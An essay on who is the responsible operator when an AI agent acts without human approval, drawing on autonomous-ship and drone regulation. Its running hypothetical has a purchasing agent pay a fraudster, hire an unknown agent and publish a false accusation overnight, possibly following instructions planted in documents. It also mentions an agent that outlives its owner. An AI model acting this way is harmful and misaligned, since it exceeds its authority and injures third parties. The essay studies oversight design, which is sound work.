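# Who is the responsible operator when an AI agent acts without human approval: the record of uncrewed ships and aircraft

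## What it means to be the operator of a machine that acts alone

In ordinary speech, the operator of a machine is the person working its controls. In law, the responsible operator is the person or organisation that the law treats as running the machine and holds to the duties of running it, even if they weren't working the controls at the time. The difference matters mainly when nobody is at the controls, as with some ships and aircraft and, routinely, with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in the world toward a goal without anyone approving each step. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares language models, which produce text on request, to copilots, and agents, which plan a task such as ordering goods and then carry it out, to autopilots.

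Take a small importer that rents a purchasing agent from a software company. The software company built the agent on another firm's model and runs it on a third firm's servers. One night, with nobody approving anything, the agent engages a second agent belonging to somebody else, pays a $40,000 deposit against forged documents, and publishes a false accusation against one of the importer's rivals. Five parties could be called the operator:

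- The model developer trained the model that selected the actions. It never saw the importer's instructions as a whole, and may not know that a purchasing agent exists. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that company, which sells access to its models in this way, has no reliable way to join a customer's separate requests into one session of agent activity.
- The software company wrote the agent's standing instructions, connected it to a payment system and a publishing tool, and can switch it off. It picked neither the supplier nor the rival.
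- The server host supplied the computing power and could cut it. It has no reason to know what its customers' programs are buying.
- The importer set the goal, supplied the money and stood to profit. It may have no idea how the agent works.
- The owner of the second agent put that agent on the market. This owner may be hard to find, or dead. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe an agent that earns enough to pay its own server bills and goes on running for years after its owner has died.

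(EU law has its own words for two of these: the software company, which supplies the system under its own name, is a provider, and the importer, which uses it under its own authority, is a deployer.)

Under one philosophical usage, none of the five is an operator. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call a machine's designers, manufacturers and regulators its "enablers", and hold that a fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. This fairly describes the night in question, so a closer study of who did what will not identify the operator. A legislature or a court has to assign the role, and the right choice depends on the role's purpose.

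### Three questions inside "who is responsible?"

One purpose of the operator role might be safety. Somebody should have capped the agent's payments, arranged a check on the documents and kept the publishing tool switched off until it was needed. This duty applies before any harm occurs, so a party can breach it even if nothing goes wrong.

Another question is who must bear each loss, both the $40,000 that has gone and the custom the rival has lost. A third is who should be punished, whether by a fine, a lost licence or, in a bad case, prison. Punishment usually depends on what a person intended, knew or neglected, whereas civil courts sometimes order compensation from a party that did nothing wrong. The three questions can therefore have different answers. A legal system could, without contradiction, require the software company to build in a spending limit, make the importer compensate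 the rival, and punish only the forger.

Philosophers divide responsibility further. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates four kinds: culpability, the duty to explain oneself to other people, the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens, and "active" responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. In maritime law, *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* (Leite Neves da Luz) similarly separates the operational responsibility of a ship's master (the person in command), the accountability of those who build and run the software, and legal liability. A rule that names an operator may settle only one of these matters.

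### In, on and out of the loop

How much anyone could have done that night depends on what role the humans had in controlling the machine. The usual vocabulary for these roles draws heavily on the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on a human command (a human in the loop), robots that act under the supervision of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and robots that act without human input (out of the loop).

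Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give a sharper test for the first two terms. A human is in the loop if the process produces nothing without her contribution, and on the loop if it runs by default but she can stop or change it. If the deposit waits until the importer taps "approve", the importer is in the loop. If it goes out in ten minutes unless someone objects, the importer is on the loop, provided someone is awake to object. The test applies to each function separately. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route subject to the driver's veto, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. Similarly, a purchasing agent might need approval for payments but not for publishing.

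Baum and Laux also count reviewing the record afterwards and setting limits beforehand as being on the loop. An importer who reads the log the next morning can change future purchases but cannot recall the deposit. A $5,000 cap set the week before would have blocked that payment while everyone slept.

The obvious remedy, having a human approve every act, can defeat the purpose of using an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence at dozens of items an hour. If she has to approve each one, she is back to making every decision individually. Approval also does not guarantee attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect evidence of "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving actions but stop checking them. They also cite experienced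 programmers who treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

Usage data partly support this. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure was above 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems right for programmers at a screen, but the data offer little evidence about an importer who is asleep while an agent acts. The company also estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its public interface had a human in the loop in some way, but that estimate relies on its own model's classification of isolated actions, nearly half of them in software engineering.

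### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for a growing class of machines, it is unfair to hold anybody responsible for what the machine does when nobody is at the controls. He starts from the widely accepted condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. On his account, the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from maker to user by setting out what the machine will do. By switching the machine on, the user accepts responsibility for that behavior, and the maker is responsible for anything else. For example, the user is responsible if a candle in normal use burns the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

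Sometimes nobody is. A technician steers a Mars rover by radio, through a sandstorm and a twenty-minute delay, and loses it in a hole. Society absorbs the cost. Matthias then changes one detail. The rover now learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and its own software picks the route into the hole. The technician gave no such command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing. From cases like this Matthias builds a general argument:

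1. As programming moves from written instructions to trained networks, programmers lose the ability to read and check what they have made.
2. The machine's surroundings, and no longer just its original program, shape what it does.
3. A machine that learns in use will make mistakes in use, because trial and error is how it learns.
4. In more and more settings human supervision is impossible, either in principle, because the machine has better information or works too fast, or because it would cost too much.
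5. Society will not give these machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the work.

The result is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible under the usual tests. The point about cost applies most directly to AI agents. Matthias gives the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, and notes that if every such machine could have an expert behind it, nobody would need the machine. The same argument could apply to a purchasing agent that works at night.

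*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. The law cannot hold the agent responsible because it has no legal personhood. The developer cannot predict what the agent will do. The user who wrote the request cannot either, because the agent may make a mistake, pursue something other than what the user meant, or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads. The forged documents could have contained such instructions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that opaque and complicated systems cause the same problem even when they do not learn on the job, and that large bureaucracies caused it long before AI. Political theorists call the bureaucratic version the problem of many hands.

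Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, as one thing, and this is where his argument overreaches. Control over the particular act is a plausible condition for blame, but someone who lacked that control may still have had a duty to take precautions, and may still owe compensation.

His premise about prediction also proves less than it seems to. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that foreseeability in law concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. The importer could not have foreseen these forged documents, but could easily have foreseen that an agent with access to a bank account might one day pay a fraudster.

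Hindriks and Veluwenkamp go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. A gap requires that blame be fitting and that no human be open to it, and they think one of these conditions always fails. Either the harm was an accident, so blame is out of place, or somebody is indirectly to blame, like a drunk who cannot control himself now but could have stopped drinking earlier. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), they list designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators as candidates for such blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues reach a related result by asking who owes an explanation instead of who deserves blame. On their view, whoever sets an agent's limits had a chance to guard against the type of harm it caused, and so must answer for that harm even if she did everything properly. The provider and the user may each owe a full answer for the same event, so the likely problem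 is too many responsible parties. But Baum and colleagues leave open who must compensate the victim, and they set aside cases with several agents working for several principals, such as the importer's.

Another view is that a gap in blame is tolerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges occasionally collapse through nobody's fault and that society accepts this if the builders kept the risk as low as was feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bridges have known standards of reasonable care, and that whether anyone can set such standards for AI is the question in dispute. What remains of Matthias's argument seems to be a claim about punishment, that an agent will sometimes do real damage when no human has done anything bad enough to punish.

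### A named person without the means

A law could close most of the remaining gap by naming someone, but Leite Neves da Luz doubts that this is enough. He writes about the MASS Code, the International Maritime Organization's 2026 safety code for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships, which keeps a human master for every ship. He thinks the likelier danger is a capability gap, in which a named person is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to fulfil that responsibility. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes the same problem under an older name, the "responsibility-authority double bind".

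If a statute had named the importer as the operator, there would have been someone to sue, but the agent would have been no safer unless the importer could monitor and stop it. The importer would have needed an alert that its agent had engaged another one, with enough time to act before the money moved. It would also have needed a rental contract that let it halt the agent itself, rather than only ask the software company to do so, and a stop control that worked at two in the morning. Mitchell and colleagues write that the burden of overseeing agents now falls almost entirely on users, while the tools users would need are virtually absent.

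Naming someone as responsible can therefore close a responsibility gap while opening a capability gap. How bad that is depends on the purpose of naming them. A party can pay compensation without having controlled anything, as insurers do, but punishment and a duty of safe operation both presuppose that the person could have acted otherwise. It also matters who is named. A company that knows it will answer for an agent can refuse to deploy it until the supplier provides logs and a stop control, but an employee on the night shift generally cannot.

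### Why ships and drones, and where the likeness ends

Lawmakers have already had to deal with these problems in ships and drones. Each operates at a distance for its owner's purposes and can injure people who never dealt with the owner. Ships are the older case by centuries. Leibo and colleagues explicitly compare them with AI agents, noting that a ship can do immense harm far from home and that its owner may be foreign or hidden behind a string of shell companies. A drone flying out of its pilot's sight can fall on a passer-by. The importer's rival is in much the same position, having signed no contract with any of the five parties. The injuries differ, since a purchasing agent mostly damages finances and reputations.

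The main difference between a ship and an AI agent is that a ship is a single physical object in one place. An official can register it, and a court can seize and sell it to pay a claim, even when the owner never appears. Leibo and colleagues call this quality addressability, meaning that there is something stable to identify and subject to consequences, and they expect it to be harder to secure for AI agents. Blycha and colleagues find that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. An agent may also create further agents, including copies of itself.

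It is unclear what a bailiff acting for the rival could take. The host owns the servers, which may be running other customers' work, and the developer owns the model and sells access to it elsewhere. Deleting the running copy of the agent would raise no money, and the software company could start an identical one within minutes.

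## Ships: one human master, even with nobody aboard

International law already requires somebody to be in charge of every ship. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies, to keep a register of its ships, have surveyors inspect each one, and ensure that each is in the charge of a master and officers with suitable qualifications. The flag state must also exercise jurisdiction over the master and hold inquiries into serious accidents on the high seas. The drafters had conventional ships in mind, but as Leite Neves da Luz points out, they required qualified and effective control without specifying that it be exercised from the bridge.

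### The master and the Company

Staff at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, compiled the treaty provisions on a master's duties to find out which duties somebody else could perform. The list fills more than twenty pages of IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024). The master works out the ship's stability before departure, reports dangerous goods lost overboard, and may refuse cargo to keep the ship safe. A master can also sign a salvage contract that binds the owner. But the duty to rescue people in danger at sea falls on the master personally, and under the 1989 salvage convention the owner is not liable if the master fails in it.

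The firm that has taken on responsibility for operating a ship has its own duties, in addition to the master's, under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code. The main treaty on safety at sea (SOLAS) makes the Code mandatory. This firm, which the Code calls "the Company", must hold a certificate of compliance, and each of its ships must hold a separate certificate. Before issuing the ship's certificate, inspectors check that people ashore and aboard follow an approved safety management system, a set of written procedures.

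The Company must ensure that the master is properly qualified and has the support the job needs. It must also put in writing that the master has overriding authority over decisions on safety and pollution. Under SOLAS, neither the Company, the charterer nor anyone else may constrain the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, the ship's safety and security require. If the crew abandon a ship that has lost dangerous goods overboard, the Company takes over the master's duty to report the loss.

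The importer's purchasing agent has neither a Company nor a master. The software company comes closest to being the Company, since it wrote the standing instructions and can switch the agent off, although the importer decides what the agent is for. A master would be harder to find. The importer could tell an employee to watch the agent, but a manager could ordinarily overrule that employee, whereas a ship's Company may not overrule a master on a question of safety.

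### How the single-master rule came about

In April 2023, a joint working group of the IMO's safety, legal and port formalities committees agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master might not need to be aboard, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else was aboard, but should always have the means to intervene.

When the group met again in May 2024, one delegation argued that a master's overriding authority and responsibility cannot be delegated, whatever the technology, and that the ISM Code as drafted implies a master on board. The group accepted the point about delegation and added that a master may still delegate certain tasks, but did not say which. Two years later, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided that it needed no separate provisions on the subject at that stage, according to the *Report of the Maritime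 Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. So the twenty-page list of duties still does not show which ones a master can delegate to a subordinate or to software.

Delegates also worried about what would happen if the link failed while the master was ashore and crew were aboard. One suggestion was that somebody aboard with a master's qualifications should take over until the link returned. Others replied that qualifications alone would not settle who could step in. Another concern was that masters working in shifts might struggle to exercise command properly if they held it for only a few hours, although the IMO report notes that ferries commonly change masters this way. The group passed the question of crewed ships with masters ashore to the Maritime Safety Committee.

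A remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions, may be in a different country from the flag state. One delegation observed that such a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. The Legal Committee had already concluded that the two countries would need to make arrangements with each other, and the working group saw no need to go further.

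### What the MASS Code asks of a master

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026, with effect from 1 July. It covers cargo ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction, whether or not anyone is aboard, and applies where the flag state finds existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The code is voluntary and uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall". IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 for entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. Several delegations in May 2026 called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

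The rules on the master are short:

- Every ship under the Code should have a human master responsible for it, regardless of the mode of operation, with the means to intervene when necessary.
- The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times. There is no exception for hours when software is steering.
- The master may be aboard or at a remote operations centre. If there are crew or other people on the ship, the master should be there too.
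- Several masters may be responsible in turn during one voyage, but only one at any given time.
- When command passes to a centre, within one or between two, the incoming master should have enough time and resources to establish situational awareness, and should be fully familiar with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility.

The third rule is the committee's answer to the question about crewed ships, but it may be too broad. The Code also provides for an uncrewed ship that picks up survivors, who should then be able to talk to the remote operations centre. On a literal reading of the rule, the master should then be aboard too, because there are people on the ship. The drafters presumably did not intend this.

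The Code's definition of "situational awareness", the term used in the last rule, covers perceiving the ship's surroundings and the state of its systems, understanding what these mean, and projecting what will happen next. There are also technical conditions that two places should never be able to exercise control at once, that the ship and the centre should both show which place has it, and that control should not lapse during the transfer.

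If the importer followed the same rules, a night supervisor could not take charge of the purchasing agent just by receiving a password. She would first have to learn what the agent was trying to buy, which suppliers it was dealing with and what it was likely to do next. She would not have to stay awake all night. Masters of ordinary ships sleep while an officer keeps watch, and under the Code remote operators may keep watch from a centre, with alerts reaching the master at all times. By this standard the importer was free to go to bed, but failed because nobody was on watch and no alert could wake anyone.

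IMO changed its approach to the watchkeepers' training. MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* (2023) reported that in June 2023 the committee noted its working group's position that the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping did not apply to masters and operators ashore. Under the Code, remote operators should nevertheless be at least as well qualified as that convention requires and have extra training in remote work. A flag state may also treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the watchkeeping rules can extend to the people in it. One delegation objected in May 2026 that nobody yet had enough experience with such centres to judge whether this was sound.

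### Which decisions need the master's approval

The Code defines "agent" more broadly than the term is used for AI agents, as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. These actions include gathering information and making decisions as well as moving the rudder. One piece of software may therefore steer while another supervises it. For each ship, a document called the Concept of Operations should set out which functions run autonomously or remotely, which agents perform and supervise them, and where those agents are. The Code evidently uses "responsible" in two senses, since software can have the job of steering but the master responsible for the ship must be human.

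The master's involvement varies with the function. Navigation software should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has verified that it is correct and approved it, so the master is in the loop for this decision. The software then follows the route within preset limits and alerts the master if conditions call for a departure from the plan. When avoiding collisions, the software should act in good time and follow the international collision regulations, but the Code does not require it to wait for anyone's approval. The master is on the loop for these actions and can override them.

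In purchasing, the equivalent would be for the importer to approve a plan that named the goods, the acceptable suppliers and the maximum deposit, and to let the agent negotiate within it. Hiring an unknown second agent or publishing anything about a rival would fall outside the plan and trigger an alert. The $40,000 deposit might not have triggered one. If the supplier was on the approved list, or if the importer added it that night after looking at the forged documents, the payment would have gone out with a human's approval. The Code calls for the master to verify the plan, and a person can check a sea route against charts from an independent source. The importer would have needed a similar independent check, such as a call to the supplier's bank.

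### What stands behind the title

A master ashore depends entirely on equipment and on other people's work. The Code defines an override as taking over control of a function that is running autonomously or remotely. For navigation, the means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the system they control, and immediate in effect. AI agents may fail the independence condition most easily. Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window relies on the agent to read the message and comply, whereas cancelling its payment credentials at the bank does not require its cooperation.

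Each ship should also have a plan for when the master cannot intervene. An approved description sets out the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. If the ship strays outside them, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers defined in advance and assessed for risk. A lost connection can also trigger this state. If attackers compromise a remote operations centre, a separate mechanism should cut the centre off, and the ship should stay in its fallback state until a secure centre or somebody aboard takes control.

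Purchasing agents are easier to stop safely than ships. A stopped ship can drift or obstruct other ships, so its fallback must be chosen with care. An agent that loses contact with its supervisor can usually just stop paying and publishing. The importer may lose money on a missed order, but there is no risk of a collision.

Under the Code, ships and centres should keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including the software's decisions. They should give these logs to the flag state or to accident investigators on request. Thirty days is probably long enough for a collision, because people tend to notice one, but it looks short for a false accusation that the rival might not discover for months.

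Software should be auditable and traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. In the importer's case, an investigator could then at least find the model developer, the software company and the importer, though this would not settle how to divide the blame among them.

Software should also be transparent and explainable for all its decision-making processes. A strict reading could rule out the unreadable trained networks that Matthias wrote about. Leite Neves da Luz proposes a milder reading, under which the master must be able to judge whether an output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for, but nobody needs to reconstruct every computational step. His reading seems more workable, though it gives a flag state less to check.

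The operator should re-evaluate the Concept of Operations whenever hardware or software changes, and a major update can require a new survey of the ship. An AI agent's behavior may change when the model developer replaces the underlying model, and the importer might not know about the replacement.

The Company's safety management system should cover any remote operations centre involved, set out in writing who does what, and preserve the master's overriding authority. Under the Code, a separate firm that runs one or more centres could also set up its own safety management system and obtain its own certificates, on the model of the ISM Code, if the flag state is satisfied. This is optional, and the firm's system supplements the Company's without replacing it. Such a centre may serve several ships, each with its own staffing document. A small importer with no night shift might hire a similar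 firm to watch its AI agents. The shipping model suggests that the importer or the software company would still keep its own duties.

### Is the master a figurehead?

A critic could object that this gives an office worker the title of master and the responsibility, but little influence over the ship, because software plans the route, monitors traffic and steers. Leite Neves da Luz raises a careful version of this objection when he worries about a capability gap. He thinks a master needs accurate and intelligible information, enough time to act on it, clear lines of authority, and records that can later show whether intervention was realistically possible.

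The Code has a provision for each of these, which counts against the objection. A bare rule that "the master is responsible" would have been much easier to write. The master also keeps the legal power to defy the Company on matters of safety, and so is more than a figurehead. Having exactly one master at a time also helps after an accident, because no one can claim to have thought a colleague was in command.

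The Code says remote operators should have "ample time" and "sufficient information" but gives no figures, so ample could mean ten seconds or ten minutes. The flag state decides what is enough when it approves the ship, and two flag states could decide differently. The general duty to make an override possible applies to every ship under the Code, but the more exact conditions for navigation, including independence and the master's approval of the voyage plan, are in a part whose chapters a flag state may agree to waive. The waiver is probably meant to spare ships with conventional navigation, but a lenient flag state could use it to keep the master and drop some of the controls.

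The objection is harder to answer when the link is dead. The master is responsible at all times, and the Code makes no exception for a ship that has stopped responding. An uncrewed ship in that condition does whatever its designers decided and its flag state approved. The master may have approved the voyage and could have refused to take command, but has no control while the link is down. If the fallback state is a bad one, the fault lies mainly with the people who chose it. The objection seems right about this case, at least if "responsible" means "to blame".

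Rescue at sea is another difficult case. Article 98 of UNCLOS requires flag states to make masters help people in distress, as far as can reasonably be expected of them. A master ashore can turn the ship around but cannot lower a rope. Leite Neves da Luz argues that appointing a master cannot ensure compliance with this duty unless the ship and the centre are designed to make help possible. The qualification in Article 98 could also become an excuse, because less can reasonably be expected of a master whose ship has no usable rescue gear. The Code guards against this by stating that each ship should have its own rescue plan, equipment that people can use with no crew present, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay.

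### No rule on who pays or who goes to prison

The MASS Code does not allocate civil or criminal liability. One of its stated objectives is to address responsibility for operating and overseeing these ships, but it covers only whose job it is to keep the ship safe. If an uncrewed cargo ship sinks a fishing boat, the Code will help investigators establish who was in command and what the software did, but the fishermen's claim for compensation will depend on other law, chiefly the rules on shipowners' liability and insurance.

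IMO's members knew they were leaving this out. At the May 2026 session, one state wanted the preamble to emphasize liability, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships. The preamble the committee adopted does not mention it. The joint working group had earlier left any liability from connectivity problems to the Legal Committee.

The Code may still affect liability indirectly. Leite Neves da Luz expects the way flag states apply it to shape what regulators and the industry regard as reasonable, and a court deciding whether a shipping company was negligent might well look at the same practice. After a collision on the high seas, an older rule, Article 97 of UNCLOS, allows only the flag state or the person's own country to prosecute or discipline the master or anyone else in the ship's service. The wording seems to cover people working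 ashore. If so, a country that hosts the remote operations centre could not prosecute a foreign master who caused a fatal collision from there, unless the ship flew its flag.

The importer's rival would be in much the same position as the fishermen. If every AI agent were required to have a master, the rival could have called someone that night, perhaps in time to have the accusation taken down, but the rule would not have settled who had to pay for the lost business.

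### A trial period without a plan

IMO intends to learn from the voluntary Code before it writes the binding one, and in May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee agreed to hold an "experience-building phase" to do so. Its working group then ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. The committee postponed the discussion to its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). In early December, five months after the Code took effect, there was therefore still no agreed form for reporting experience with it and no specification for the database that will hold the reports.

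Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea has proposed a three-stage phase like the one IMO used for its ballast water convention. One Sea, an industry association, is pressing for strict deadlines. In May, some delegations replied that the quality of the rules should come before the 2030 target, and others said that many developing countries lack the experts to oversee such ships. The Cook Islands asked what would happen to the seafarers.

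The content of the reports will matter more than their number. A count of voyages completed without an accident would show little about whether masters can intervene, because on most voyages they don't need to. Leite Neves da Luz would test the arrangement where it is likely to fail: transfers of command between centres, poor connections, alerts from several ships at once, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override under time pressure. He would also collect near misses and failed interventions, which shipping companies may be reluctant to report.

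## Aircraft: from the pilot in command to the operating company

Like a ship, an aircraft with people aboard has one person in charge, the pilot in command. When the United States wrote general rules for small commercial drones, it also gave each drone a pilot in command, on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since been shifting responsibility from that pilot to the company behind the flight. It began by granting exceptions to individual companies. In August 2025 it proposed making companies responsible for the whole class of flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the pilot cannot see the drone.

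### A pilot in command on the ground

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations governs drones under 55 pounds. The pilot needs an FAA certificate, must normally keep the drone in sight, and may fly only one at a time. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reported more than 430,000 registrations under Part 107.

Every flight must have a remote pilot in command. *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), makes this pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the drone and "the final authority" over it. Someone else may work the controls. FAA guidance reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating* treats the "person manipulating the controls" as a separate participant and likens the remote pilot in command to the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft.

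The pilot must also ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft if it goes out of control for any reason. This duty applies even when the pilot can do nothing to stop the drone, so the pilot can comply only by taking precautions beforehand, such as not flying over a crowded beach. Matthias's argument that nobody controls the machine at the crucial moment is weaker against this kind of duty, because the pilot chose where to fly.

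Even when software flies the entire route, the pilot needs a working link to the drone, the National Academies explain, because someone who cannot take direct command cannot avoid a collision or give way to other aircraft. Part 107 therefore gives responsibility and the means of control to the same person, which is its great strength. It is also expensive. An importer who followed the same rule would pay an employee to watch one AI purchasing agent all night, ready to take over, and would gain little over having the employee do the buying.

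### The waiver and its "Responsible Person"

A company needs a waiver from the FAA to have one pilot fly several drones at once, or fly them out of sight. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) allowed a single pilot at Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, to operate up to 50 drones at once. The waiver was valid from May 2023 until May 2025 and covered flights over places that were sparsely populated or closed to the public.

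The waiver kept the remote pilot in command and added a Responsible Person above the pilot. This individual is "directly responsible for safety of operations conducted under this Waiver" and, under another clause, "responsible to the FAA for the safe conduct of the operations". Wing, as the waiver holder, is responsible for strictly observing its terms.

Most of the Responsible Person's specific tasks are administrative. The Responsible Person must brief the pilot, the observers and anyone at the controls on the waiver's terms, document the briefing, keep current lists of pilots and aircraft for inspection, and warn other airspace users before any flight above 200 feet. The pilot still does the practical safety work, and must identify obstacles, plan routes that the drones follow automatically, test each drone's "land now" function, and make sure that a failure in one drone cannot spread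 to the others.

Because the FAA did not waive the pilot-in-command rule, two people were "directly responsible" for the same flight. Their separate tasks would settle some disputes about who was at fault. If the pilot had never heard of the height limit, the Responsible Person had probably failed to brief them, whereas the pilot would be at fault for skipping the test of the "land now" function. But the Responsible Person must also ensure that the pilot complies with every provision, so they would have to answer for the skipped test too, perhaps without having been at the site. Only the pilot had final authority over the flight. The waiver let Wing decide whether the Responsible Person could ground a careless pilot, and without that power the role would be a clear example of a capability gap.

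The FAA could cancel the waiver if any provision was breached, whoever was at fault, and Wing could then no longer fly this way. The waiver did not affect state law, so anyone injured by a drone would have had the same claims as before.

If the importer's software company had needed such a waiver, it would have had to name a manager on it. The manager would have kept a list of the company's running agents and a record of who had been told the rules. These would have been useful to an investigator the next morning, but neither would have stopped the $40,000 deposit.

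A single operator can also need many waivers. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, describes a pipeline operator managing 20 of them to keep its inspection flights going. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry association AUVSI, similarly calls the system a patchwork that has been hard to scale up. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told FLYING that there was "a little bit of the Wild West out there" and that he would rather regulate to a common standard and then check compliance.

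### Part 108: the company as operator

The FAA published its proposed common standard, Part 108, on 7 August 2025 (FAA 2025). The proposal drew more than a million comments. It would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds to make routine BVLOS flights no higher than 400 feet, for purposes such as delivering packages, spraying crops and surveying land.

The proposal's preamble, as Pilot Institute quotes it, observes that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". Part 108 accordingly has no pilot in command and requires no pilot's certificate. It divides the job among several parties:

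- The operator is usually a company, and it needs the FAA's permission to fly. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a permit would be enough for lower-risk work with a limited fleet. Larger fleets and heavier or faster drones would require a certificate, for which the FAA would examine the company more thoroughly and require a training program and a safety management system.
- The operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training and compliance with the rules.
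- Flight coordinators watch the flights and intervene if necessary to keep them safe.
- The manufacturer tests the drones, publishes their operating limits, and declares that they meet standards written by industry bodies and accepted by the FAA.
- An automated data service provider supplies the information that keeps drones apart from one another. The operator can hire one or do the work itself.

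The fact sheet describes the supervisor and coordinators under a heading about certificated companies. But the proposal, as Commercial UAV News quotes it, also requires permit holders to have a supervisor. Hobbyists are the main exception. They could fly a single drone within ten nautical miles of the coordinator without a supervisor or a company manual.

The proposed text makes the supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" safety and security across the company's whole fleet. Part 107 uses nearly the same words about a pilot and one drone. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that there is no longer a certified remote pilot and the supervisor is responsible instead.

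But the words mean something different in the new setting. A pilot has final authority over a flight because the pilot can turn the aircraft around. The supervisor may oversee dozens of aircraft and does not direct any particular one. The supervisor controls who works as a coordinator, what coordinators learn, and whether the company follows its own procedures.

The coordinator is closer to the old pilot but has fewer controls, because Part 108 drones must have what the FAA calls simplified user interaction, meaning that software keeps the drone stable and leaves little for the human to control. A coordinator needs five hours of supervised experience with the particular make and model, and another five hours every year to stay current. The company, not the FAA, decides whether its coordinators and supervisor are qualified.

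### Who would be the operator of an AI agent?

Part 108 identifies the operator in advance by requiring a company to apply to the FAA before its drones can fly. The application must state the area the company wants to use, the approximate number of flights a day, and what will happen if a drone loses contact. The applicant has told the FAA that it is in charge, so nobody has to work out afterwards which of several firms was the operator.

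If AI agents that spend money needed a permit, the software company could apply to run purchasing agents for its customers. Its application would state what the agents may buy, how much they may spend and what they do when no human responds. The importer would then be like the customer of a drone delivery service, who chooses the goods and the address but does not operate the drone. The importer could instead apply itself. It would then be like a farm that buys a drone to spray its own fields, which would be the operator under Part 108 even though another company built the drone and wrote its software.

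Both arrangements seem workable. The first looks better for a small importer that rents its agent, since the software company has more control over how the agent works. But the importer should still bear some responsibility, because it can give its agent a reckless goal or access to far too much money, while a person who orders a package by drone can do little to make the flight dangerous.

The model developer's position would resemble that of the drone manufacturer. Under Part 108, a manufacturer would have to test its drones, publish instructions on their limits and keep collecting flight data after the sale, but would not have to know what each customer was delivering. The developer could meet a comparable duty without seeing the importer's instructions, for example by publishing the kinds of forged document its model tends to miss.

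The aircraft rules are harder to apply to the second agent. Drone companies share their planned routes through approved data services, and their drones must be able to detect aircraft that broadcast a position. An agent that hires another agent overnight has no equivalent way to find out whether anyone has approved the hired agent, who operates it, or what it is about to do.

### Whom the FAA could punish

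Under Part 107, the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot who flies carelessly. Part 108 would not require the supervisor or the coordinators to hold an FAA certificate, so this sanction would largely disappear for the people who run BVLOS flights. The company would hold the permission to fly and would be the one that could lose it.

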